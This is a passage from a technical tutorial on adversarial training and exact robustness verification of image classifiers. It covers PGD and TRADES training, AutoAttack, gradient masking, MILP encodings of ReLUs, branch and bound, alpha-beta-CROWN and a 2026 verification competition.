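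When several images tie for the highest loss, the right direction depends on all of them. For losses that are convex in the weights, the version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the valid slopes as all weighted averages of the gradients at the tied images. Latorre et al. used this idea to build a training method that approximates the steepest direction from a finite set of attacked copies, as described in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). On CIFAR-10, the method was more stable than PGD training and gained robustness faster in the early stages. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, and Latorre et al. write that current theory can't explain why.

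The evidence for step 4 comes mostly from experiments. In those by Mądry and colleagues, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily on both datasets. Exact ties are probably rare. Random starts also produce different attacked copies of the same image from one epoch to the next, which may provide some of the averaging.

### The first recipes and the size of the network

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. After standard training, it classified 99.2% of the unperturbed test images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM. Adversarial training with the PGD settings given earlier lowered accuracy on unperturbed images only to 98.8%, and accuracy under the strongest attack was 89.3%.

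Attacks transferred from another network were weaker. When the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 95.7% on MNIST under the strongest PGD attack and 64.2% on CIFAR-10 under 7-step PGD.

Their CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet with layers ten times wider than usual. The extra width raised accuracy on unperturbed images by 7.9 points, from 79.4%, and accuracy under 20-step PGD by 2.1 points, from 43.7%. Mądry and colleagues explain the need for capacity geometrically. A simple boundary may separate the training images but still cut through the boxes around them, and a boundary that goes around every box has to be more complicated.

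Greater capacity makes the network harder to verify later, because wider layers have more ReLUs that may be unstable. The choice of activation raises a similar conflict between training and verification. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which smooth substitutes for the ReLU improved adversarial training, apparently because the ReLU's kinks make it harder to find adversarial examples. But a smooth unit has no "on" and "off" cases in which it is exactly linear, so the usual way of splitting a verification problem doesn't apply to it.

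### Choosing the radius

The training radius should be at least as large as the radius used in verification. Mądry and colleagues' networks were at least as accurate against attacks at smaller radii as at the training radius, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after the attack radius exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

In curriculum adversarial training, which Amini and colleagues mention, some researchers start with weak attacks and strengthen them as training proceeds. Raising $\varepsilon$ gradually from zero would apply the same idea, and could let the network learn to separate the classes before it has to keep whole boxes apart. This should matter most for small networks and large radii, where training at the full radius from the start can fail altogether. The recipes below for large CIFAR-10 networks specify a radius of 8/255 without a gradual increase, so the increase doesn't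 seem essential for large networks.

Robustness in one norm doesn't carry over reliably to others. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against three kinds of change at once: those that alter no pixel value by more than 0.03, those with a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, and those whose absolute values sum to at most 12. At each step, their attack tries the best move for each limit and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The network kept 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose among the three, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods that ran separate attacks. Other changes, such as shifts and rotations, can fall outside all three limits, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites earlier findings that even the best models are vulnerable to them.

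### The TRADES loss

Plain adversarial training uses only the attacked images, so a network gets no separate credit for being right about the original. TRADES, a loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the original image. In the second, $D$ measures how far the class probabilities at the attacked image differ from those at the original, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The attack tries to change the network's output as much as possible and makes no use of the label. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance. (Xiong and Hsieh write it as $1/\lambda$.)

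For example, in a problem with two classes, network A might give the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the original image and 0.60 under attack, while network B gives it 0.60 and 0.55. Plain adversarial training counts only the loss on the attacked image, which is lower for A (0.51) than for B (0.60). Under TRADES with $\beta = 1$, A also has the lower loss, 0.33 against 0.52. With $\beta = 5$, B has the lower loss, 0.54 against 1.24, because A's probabilities change much more under attack. A large $\beta$ thus favors networks whose predictions change little under attack, even if they are less confident about the original image.

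The best value of $\beta$ depends on the network. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), varied $\beta$ for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. As $\beta$ rose from 2 to 6, accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images fell from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with $\beta = 3$ and was slightly lower at 6 than at 2. Earlier work had found that 5 was best for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks common in this field. Copying $\beta$ from another architecture can therefore reduce accuracy without improving robustness.

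### Data, schedule and averaging

More training images have brought some of the largest gains since 2017. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000, so researchers train diffusion models (generators that turn noise into pictures) on them and use the output as extra data. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images in training, drawing on a pool of 50 million. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Share of generated images | Unperturbed | PGD, 40 steps |
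|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 20% | 91.28 | 66.73 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 80% | 94.17 | 73.52 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Transformers need a lot of data, so the gain would probably be smaller for a convolutional network. The quality of the images matters as well as their number. Wu and colleagues list two results for a WideResNet with 36 million parameters. The 2021 network used 100 million generated images and reached 63.38% robust accuracy, while the 2023 network used 20 million from a better generator and reached 67.31%. The two training recipes may differ in other ways too.

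*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for training large WideResNets. The recipe uses TRADES with $\beta = 5$, 10 PGD steps of 2/255, and one real image for every seven generated ones. It also smooths the labels, so the target for the correct class is slightly below 1.

Their learning rate decreases along a cosine curve instead of dropping abruptly. It starts lower when there is more data, ranging from 0.3 for up to 10 million images to 0.1 for 300 million. A low final rate is useful because the updates are noisy. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than standard training, which slows convergence. The choice of optimiser can matter even more. Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 75.06%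 accuracy on unperturbed images with stochastic gradient descent and 94.35% with the Lion optimiser, but a WideResNet did about equally well with either.

Weight averaging also reduces the noise. After each update, the running average $\bar\theta$ of the weights $\theta$ becomes $\tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$. Bartoldson and colleagues use $\tau = 0.995$, so the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Averaging takes almost no extra computation, and it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about six points in the benchmark of fast methods described earlier.

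Early stopping means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. The 2023 recipe that Wu and colleagues follow sets aside 1,024 training images and attacks them with 40 steps of PGD after every epoch. Wu and colleagues skipped this step so that they could train on every image, and used the final weights. Using the final weights is safer with 50 million generated images than with the original 50,000.

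### Current robust accuracy

Researchers now compare results under AutoAttack, and the leaderboard RobustBench collects them. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, a 2023 WideResNet with 267 million parameters, trained on 50 million generated images, reached 70.69% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues raised this to 73.71% in 2024, with 93.68% on unperturbed images. Their network had 94 layers and trained on 500 million samples, 300 million of them unique generated images. Training took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

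In 2025, Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy under attack (one of their tables gives 74.94%) and 95.76% on unperturbed images. They trained a transformer with 302 million parameters for 10,000 epochs, using 50 million generated images. At their reported speed, and counting 50,000 images per epoch, training takes about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's machine-learning chips.

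Amini and colleagues reported a slightly higher figure, 75.28%, in 2024, but they reached it by modifying a network after training. They took the 73.71% network and added an operator before each activation that replaces values close to their average with that average. The same method raised the best result on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from 59.56% to 62.12%. The usual radius for ImageNet is 4/255, half that of CIFAR-10.

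The CIFAR-10 record and the training recipes have changed little since then. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed Bartoldson and colleagues' network as first on RobustBench, even though both later figures are higher. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) still trains its WideResNets with TRADES and diffusion-generated images. It gives no standard deviations for them because repeated runs would take too much computation. A one-point gap between two large networks may often come from comparing a single run of each.

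ImageNet comparisons need similar caution. *EasyRobust* (2025) runs AutoAttack on 5,000 images, while *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses a random sample of 1,000 images to compare models trained with three PGD steps. At 62% accuracy, the sampling error is about ±1.4 points with 5,000 images and ±3 points with 1,000.

Larger networks and more data probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained many WideResNets of different sizes and fitted the loss with

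$$L = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. They estimated that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs of the time.

Some of the remaining error comes from flaws in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that defeated their best network to three people and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or turned the image into a convincing picture of something else. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%. The three people were all on the research team, so the count is rough, but it suggests that a radius of 8/255 is too large for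 some CIFAR-10 images.

The fitted curves also indicated that training smaller networks on more data would make better use of the same computation. A network with 79 million parameters reached a robust accuracy of 71.59%, about a point higher than the 267-million-parameter network from 2023, with the same training computation. Smaller networks are easier to verify, but all of Bartoldson and colleagues' networks are still far larger than those in the exact verification experiments described so far, and they use a smooth activation called SiLU. Work on exact verification has to start from smaller ReLU networks with lower empirical robust accuracy.

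### How training fails

The most obvious failure is a network that gives the same answer for every image. Mądry and colleagues saw this when they trained small MNIST networks against PGD, even though the same networks could learn an accurate classifier with standard training. Training settles on a constant output because an attack can't change it, and its loss can be lower than that of a network that separates the classes but is vulnerable to attack. With ten equally likely classes, a network that always outputs equal probabilities has a loss of $\ln 10$, about 2.30, throughout every ball. A network that separates the classes but gives the correct one a probability of only 1% under attack has a loss of 4.61. The signs of this failure are a training loss stuck near 2.30 and an accuracy near 10%. A wider network or a smaller radius usually helps.

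Robust overfitting is harder to notice because the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. It typically appears after a drop in the learning rate, when robust accuracy on held-out images jumps and then declines over the following epochs. Mądry and colleagues' training curves for CIFAR-10 show the loss falling sharply at each drop in the learning rate, but those curves alone don't show whether the network was still becoming more robust on new images.

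Early stopping limits the damage, while generated data reduces the underlying problem because the network sees fewer repeated images. Methods designed for small datasets may not help once such data is available. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that two of them gain robustness but lose accuracy on unperturbed images when training includes generated data. Published figures also depend on how researchers choose a checkpoint. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports each run at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under 10-step PGD. If the checkpoint is chosen using the test images, the result will be somewhat too high.

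Adversarial training so often lowers accuracy on unperturbed images that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) treats a modest loss as a normal trade-off. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. One explanation is that some patterns in an image help predict its class but change easily under attack. A network that relies less on these patterns becomes more robust but loses useful information.

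It isn't clear how much of the loss is unavoidable. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, generated data raised both kinds of accuracy by about 17 points, so much of the loss on CIFAR-10 came from a shortage of data. With the data fixed, raising $\beta$ still lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. Their best network classifies 95.76% of such images correctly, slightly more than Mądry and colleagues' standardly trained network did in 2017, but the best standardly trained networks now come close to 100%.

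Masked gradients are the most dangerous failure for anyone who relies on attacks, because the network appears robust when it isn't. FGSM training produced them in the examples of the previous section. Very large scores can do the same, and so can any component that is flat or random. Several comparisons reveal the problem:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than PGD.
- Examples computed on another network do more damage than the network's own gradient.
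- An attack that uses no gradients beats one that does.
- Accuracy stays high as the radius grows, even beyond 0.5, where it should be no better than chance.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein (2020), combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found many published robust accuracy figures more than ten points too high.

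Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy and the other the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x') = -\frac{m(x')}{f_{(1)}(x') - f_{(3)}(x')}$$

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and the third-highest score. With scores of 5.1, 3.9 and 2.1, and the first class correct, the ratio is −1.2/3.0, or −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves the ratio at −0.4, so huge scores alone don't defeat this attack. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help the attack. It uses only the scores, so masked gradients don't affect it.

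Researchers often use tests that take less compute than the full AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* runs AutoAttack on a quarter of the test images, with 40 steps instead of 100. Bartoldson and colleagues use 40 steps of PGD on a margin loss for most of their experiments, and note that this gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does. Such tests are good enough for choosing between training settings, but the final accuracy should come from the full AutoAttack.

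A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness in an unusual defence. An attacker designs an adaptive attack for a particular network after studying how it works. If a component blocks the gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. If the output is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Maini and colleagues recall that, shortly after reviews ended for a major 2018 conference, such attacks broke many of the defences submitted to it, while adversarial training with PGD held up.

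RobustBench tries to limit overestimates of robustness by restricting which networks it accepts. A network must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input, give the same output each time for the same input, and contain no optimisation loop. Most defences that break these rules make gradient attacks harder without making the network more robust. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, particularly where AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate.

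An adaptive attack would be worth running on Amini and colleagues' operator. The operator is flat near the average, so no gradient passes through it there, which is why they add it only after training. A gradient-based attack loses the same gradients. Square Attack offers some protection against a false result, but an attack that ignores the operator in the backward pass would test more directly whether the gains of 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet are real.

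Passing these tests proves nothing, but it saves a verifier from spending its time limit on images that an attack could have settled in seconds. Before verification:

1. Check that training, attack and verifier use the same norm, radius and pixel scale.
2. Compare accuracy on unperturbed images with that of the same network after standard training, and make sure the predictions cover all classes.
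3. Plot robust accuracy on held-out images for every epoch, and choose the weights from that curve and not from the test set.
4. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, then increase the radius until it reaches chance or below.
5. Run the full AutoAttack on the images meant for the verifier, and write an adaptive attack if the network contains anything that blocks or randomises gradients.
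6. Keep the adversarial examples as counterexamples, and send only the surviving images to the verifier.

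## How an exact verifier works and what slows it

An exact verifier proves robustness by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, it looks for an image $x'$ that satisfies

$$x' \in B_\varepsilon(x), \qquad f_j(x') \ge f_y(x') \ \text{ for some } j \neq y$$

along with the equations that define the network. These conditions are the negation of robustness. If some $x'$ meets them all, the network is not robust at $x$. If they contradict each other, it is.

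The two-unit network from the hand-worked attack, with margin $m = 0.25 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$, is also small enough to verify by hand. Verifying it means determining whether the margin falls to zero or below anywhere in the square where $x_1$ and $x_2$ range from 0.4 to 0.6. The lowest margin PGD found was 0.05.

When the verifier checks one wrong class at a time, only the ReLU conditions are nonlinear. So it computes bounds to find the stable ReLUs, replaces those with linear equations, and searches over the on and off states of the rest.

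### Bounds on each unit

The cheapest bounds come from interval arithmetic. Let $l_{i-1}$ and $u_{i-1}$ be the lower and upper limits on the outputs of one layer. The limits on the next layer's pre-activations are

$$\hat l_i = W_i^+ l_{i-1} + W_i^- u_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad \hat u_i = W_i^+ u_{i-1} + W_i^- l_{i-1} + b_i$$

where $W_i^+$ keeps only the positive weights and $W_i^-$ only the negative ones. For the lower limit, each positive weight multiplies its lowest possible input and each negative weight its highest. The ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero.

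In the example, $a$ and $b$ both range from −0.2 to 0.2, so each ReLU outputs at most 0.2 and the margin is at least 0.25 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.15. This bound is negative, so it proves nothing. It is also too pessimistic, because $a$ reaches 0.2 only at (0.6, 0.6) and $b$ only at (0.6, 0.4). Interval arithmetic adds two worst cases that can't occur together. Its limits are exact in the first layer, as Tjeng and colleagues note, because the pixels vary independently, but they become increasingly loose in later layers as the errors accumulate.

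Linear programming gives tighter limits. For each unit, a solver finds the highest and lowest pre-activation that linear constraints on the earlier layers allow. This means solving two optimisation problems per unit, which is slow in a network with thousands of units.

Tjeng and colleagues therefore tighten the bounds progressively. Their verifier first computes interval bounds for each unit, which can show that some units are always on or always off. Only the remaining units go to the linear-programming solver. On one small MNIST network, this reduced the average time spent computing bounds from 7.7 to 3.4 seconds per image without lengthening the search that followed.

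### Encoding an unstable ReLU

For a unit that the bounds leave unsettled, with limits $l < 0 < u$, the verifier adds a variable $s$ that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Tjeng and colleagues express the unit's output $z$ in terms of its pre-activation $\hat z$ with four inequalities:

$$z \le \hat z - l(1-s), \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le u s, \qquad z \ge 0, \qquad s \in \{0, 1\}$$

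With $s = 0$, the last two inequalities force $z = 0$, so $z \ge \hat z$ requires the pre-activation to be zero or less. With $s = 1$, the first two force $z = \hat z$, so $z \ge 0$ requires the pre-activation to be at least zero. The encoding therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly. A problem that mixes linear inequalities with whole-number variables like $s$ is a mixed-integer linear program, and general-purpose solvers for such problems existed long before neural network verification.

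If $s$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, which is much easier to solve. The best choice of $s$ for a large output is $(\hat z - l)/(u - l)$, which leaves

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat z, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat z - l)}{u - l}$$

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, so their region is called the triangle relaxation. It contains every point on the ReLU's graph between $l$ and $u$, as well as others that are not on the graph. The error is largest at $\hat z = 0$, where the true output is zero but the triangle includes outputs up to $-lu/(u-l)$.

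The limits in the encoding strongly affect verification time. For a unit that ranges from −0.1 to 5, the largest error is about 0.1. Some earlier verifiers used symmetric limits, which for this unit would be −5 and 5 and would raise the largest error to 2.5. When Tjeng and colleagues switched their own verifier to symmetric limits, the average time per image on the same small MNIST network rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds, more than an hour.

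### The proof for the two-unit network

With limits of −0.2 and 0.2, the upper edge of the triangle for $a$ is $0.5a + 0.1$, and the edge for $b$ is $0.5b + 0.1$. Substituting both into the margin gives

$$m \ge 0.25 - (0.5a + 0.1) - (0.5b + 0.1) = 0.55 - x_1$$

Since $x_1$ is at most 0.6, the margin is at least −0.05. This bound is tighter than the interval bound, but it is still negative, so it doesn't prove the property. The relaxed margin reaches −0.05 at (0.6, 0.4), for example, where the true margin is 0.05. Such a point is a spurious counterexample because it violates the property in the relaxed network but not in the real one.

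The verifier now splits the problem on the sign of $a$. If $a \le 0$, the first ReLU outputs zero and the second outputs at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 0.05. This proves the case even though $b$ is still unstable. The case includes the flat region where some PGD runs got stuck, but that region doesn't affect the proof, which doesn't rely on gradients.

If $a \ge 0$, the first ReLU outputs $a$ itself. With the triangle for $b$, the margin is at least $1.15 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$, whose minimum is again −0.05. The verifier therefore splits this case on the sign of $b$.

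| Case | Margin | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $a \le 0$ | $0.25 - \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ | 0.05 |
| $a \ge 0$ and $b \ge 0$ | $0.25 - a - b = 1.25 - 2x_1$ | 0.05 |
| $a \ge 0$ and $b \le 0$ | $0.25 - a$ | 0.05 |

The three cases cover the whole square, so the network is robust there. The proof also shows that the margin of 0.05 PGD had already found is the true minimum.

This procedure is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of open cases, removes one, and computes a lower bound on its margin. If the bound is positive, the case is closed. Otherwise, the verifier may test the candidate counterexample on the real network. Unless this finds a real counterexample, the verifier splits the case in two. The search ends when it finds a counterexample or the list is empty. It must end because once every ReLU in a case has a fixed state, the network is linear there and a linear program gives the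 exact answer.

### What makes a query slow

The total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to running time. Tjeng and colleagues recorded these averages per image for four networks whose makers had trained them to minimise a computed upper bound on the loss:

| Network | ReLUs | Not proved stable | Classes ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
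| Large convolutional, MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer, MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ | 107,496 | 1,906 | 6.9 | 15 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long as the one with 48,064, although they had about the same number of unsettled units. They also differed in how many classes the verifier could rule out. If the highest possible score for "8" is below the lowest possible score for "3", the verifier can drop "8" from the query. It could never drop a class on the 500-unit network, which suggests that the bounds on the scores were loose. The ResNet's short time is probably misleading, because the network misclassifies 73% of the test images before any change, and the verifier doesn't need to search on those images.

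Each non-zero weight adds to the solver's work because it is a coefficient in the constraints. Tjeng and colleagues tested this effect on the 500-unit network by setting its smallest weights to zero. Removing 80% of the first layer's weights and 25% of the second layer's cut the average time from 312 to 70 seconds and the share of images that timed out from 16.5% to 3.2%. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The researchers rescaled the remaining weights to keep each layer's total absolute weight the same, so narrower first-layer intervals probably don't explain the speed-up. They suggest that the solver is faster because the problem is smaller and the coefficients span a narrower range. Removing 90% of the first layer's weights cut the time to 22 seconds, but the verifier then found counterexamples for 18.0% of the images instead of 14.4%.

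Loose bounds slow the search by making the relaxation less accurate and by failing to show that some stable units are stable. Suppose the example network had another layer, with a ReLU whose pre-activation is the margin $m$. This unit would always be on, because $m$ never falls below 0.05. But interval bounds put $m$ between −0.15 and 0.25, and the triangle relaxation puts it between −0.05 and 0.25, so either method would treat the unit as unstable. The units $a$ and $b$ are unstable under any bounding method, because their pre-activations each take both signs inside the square.

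Verifiers usually report how many units they couldn't prove stable, a count that includes both unstable units and stable ones whose bounds are too loose. Running the network on many points of the ball can partly separate the two. A unit whose input takes both signs is certainly unstable, but one whose input keeps the same sign at every tested point may still switch elsewhere in the ball. The remedy depends on which kind a unit is, because tighter bounds help with stable units, but only a smaller radius or different weights can stabilise unstable ones.

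A small true margin also makes the proof harder, because the relaxation's error has to be smaller than the margin. In the example, the true minimum is 0.05 and the triangle relaxation underestimates it by 0.10, so the verifier has to split. With the same weights and the same two unstable units, but a constant of 0.40 instead of 0.25 in the margin, the true minimum would be 0.20 and the relaxation would prove a lower bound of 0.10 without splitting.

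Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD with one random start succeeded far less often when the nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the ball. The images that an attack leaves unresolved are therefore likely to include some of the hardest ones for the verifier, and the average verification time over the whole test set understates the time these images need.

### NP-completeness and the worst case

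Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Part of this result is that a counterexample is easy to check. If we know which ReLUs are on at the counterexample, we can fix those states and confirm with one linear program that a violation exists.

The other part is that the question is as hard as any problem of this kind, because ReLU networks can encode logical formulas. Take a clause such as "$v_1$ or not $v_2$ or $v_3$", and give each variable an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The expression

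$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false. To discourage values in between, the network subtracts $x_i - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive elsewhere. The sum over all the clauses, minus these penalties, reaches the number of clauses only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output reaches this number could therefore solve any such formula quickly, and no known method can. This network needs only one hidden layer, so a shallow network isn't necessarily easy to verify.

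NP-completeness is about the hardest networks of each size, so it doesn't tell us how long a particular network and image will take. If all the ReLUs are stable, the network is linear over the ball and the query is easy, even for a large network. On the small convolutional network in the table, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier settled more than 95% of the test images without splitting.

Running times can vary greatly even within one test set. For a version of the large convolutional network trained and tested at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the verifier needed no splits for the median image but 185,500 nodes for the hardest, solving a linear program at each node.

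Anyone can check a counterexample by running a single image through the network, but a proof of robustness may consist of thousands of cases, and no known method can always make it short.

### From linear programs to graphics processors

A mixed-integer solver such as Gurobi solves a linear program at each node of its search. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, call this a bottleneck because these solvers typically run on CPUs and are too slow to match a GPU that processes thousands of cases in parallel.

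The leading verifiers now rely mainly on linear bound propagation. Starting from the margin, the verifier works backwards through the layers and replaces each unstable ReLU with a straight line above or below it, whichever keeps the result a valid lower bound. It ends with a linear function of the pixels:

$$m(x') \ge w^\top x' + c$$

Minimising this over the ball needs no solver. Each pixel takes its lowest allowed value if its weight in $w$ is positive and its highest if the weight is negative. The bound $0.55 - x_1$ in the hand proof has this form.

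The best-known verifier of this type, α,β-CROWN, is named after two sets of adjustable numbers. The triangle has two lower edges, but bound propagation can use only one lower line, so it uses $z \ge \alpha \hat z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Every $\alpha$ in this range gives a valid bound, and the verifier adjusts the $\alpha$ values by gradient ascent to raise the bound.

The numbers $\beta$ account for the splits. In a case where a unit must be on, only points with $\hat z(x') \ge 0$ matter, and the minimum over these points satisfies

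$$\min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x),\ \hat z(x') \ge 0} m(x') \ \ge\ \min_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} \big( m(x') - \beta \hat z(x') \big) \qquad \text{for any } \beta \ge 0$$

because subtracting $\beta \hat z$ can only lower the margin where $\hat z$ is positive. The right-hand side ranges over the whole ball, so the verifier can bound it by propagation. It tunes $\beta$ together with $\alpha$ and can stop at any time with a valid bound.

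*Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced this treatment of splits, reported verification up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs on a common CIFAR-10 benchmark. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) attributes the speed to bounding thousands of cases as a batch of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. Mixed-integer programming remains useful for small networks, where α,β-CROWN combines it with bounds from propagation.

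The verifier can also divide the input region into smaller boxes by splitting the ranges of the inputs instead of the states of the units. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) uses this method for control systems and reports that a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. The method suits networks with a handful of inputs. Halving the range of each pixel of an MNIST image would produce $2^{784}$ boxes, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split the states of ReLUs.

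### Choosing splits and reusing failed cases

Much of the research in 2026 aims to reduce the number of cases. A poor early split can waste a lot of computation, because the verifier may repeat the same work in both halves. α,β-CROWN usually chooses splits with filtered smart branching, which ranks the unstable units with a quick estimate, then tries a split on each of the best candidates and compares the resulting bounds.

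*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulates two levels of splits instead of one, but only near the top of the search tree, where a good choice saves the most work. One of its scores is $pq/(p+q+1)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of units that become stable on each side of a split. A split that stabilizes five units on each side scores 2.3, while one that stabilizes nine on one side and one on the other scores 0.8. The method solved up to 57% more instances.

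Li and colleagues split on the unit whose relaxation error does the most to make the margin negative at the spurious counterexample. In the hand proof, their formula gives the point (0.6, 0.4), where $a = 0$ and $b = 0.2$. The triangle for $b$ is exact there, and the triangle for $a$ is off by 0.1, so the method would split on $a$ first. A unit with a wider range does not always have a larger error. In one of their examples, a unit ranging from −2 to 18 has an error of 1 at the relevant point, while a unit ranging from −4 to 4 has an error of 2.

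In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) save time by skipping levels of the tree. The lower bound usually rises as the verifier fixes more units, so their method fixes several at once. If it goes further than necessary, it searches back for the first level at which the proof works. This reduced the average time by 17–30% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

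Failed searches can also provide constraints, called cuts, that apply elsewhere in the tree. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists with unit 3 on and unit 7 off. It can then add

$$s_3 - s_7 \le 0$$

to every other case, which excludes that combination before the verifier splits on either unit. Davis and Wu (2026), in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, also record implications between units, for example that unit 3 can only be on if unit 9 is on. A cut that lists both units as on can then drop unit 9, which makes it shorter and lets it exclude more cases. Their method proved up to 34% more instances than the same verifiers without it.

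*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) carries excluded combinations from one query to the next. A combination that is impossible at a radius of 0.1 is also impossible at 0.05, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one, but the reverse is not always true. Reusing exclusions made some tasks up to 1.9 times faster, including the search for the largest radius at which an image is robust.

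These gains can't simply be added together, because they come from different benchmarks and starting points, several are best cases, and the methods remove some of the same unnecessary work.

### Network sizes in the 2026 competition

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University developed over two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The benchmarks included these classifiers and, for comparison, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks used since 2017:

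| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 116 s |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 575,000 and 1.1 million | 784 and 3,072 | 180 | 30 s |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 s |
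| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 min |

Current tools can therefore load image classifiers with millions of parameters and attempt to verify them in a couple of minutes per image, and the largest entry has over a hundred million. These sizes don't show how many proofs succeed, and neither do the scores, because the tool with the most points on a benchmark gets the full 100 even if it left most instances undecided. Parameter count is also a poor guide to how many units are unstable at the chosen radius.

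Some instances need no search. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs PGD and then bound propagation without splitting, and it finished ninth of thirteen. Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, built it partly to expose benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish good verifiers from basic ones.

### How far to trust a proof

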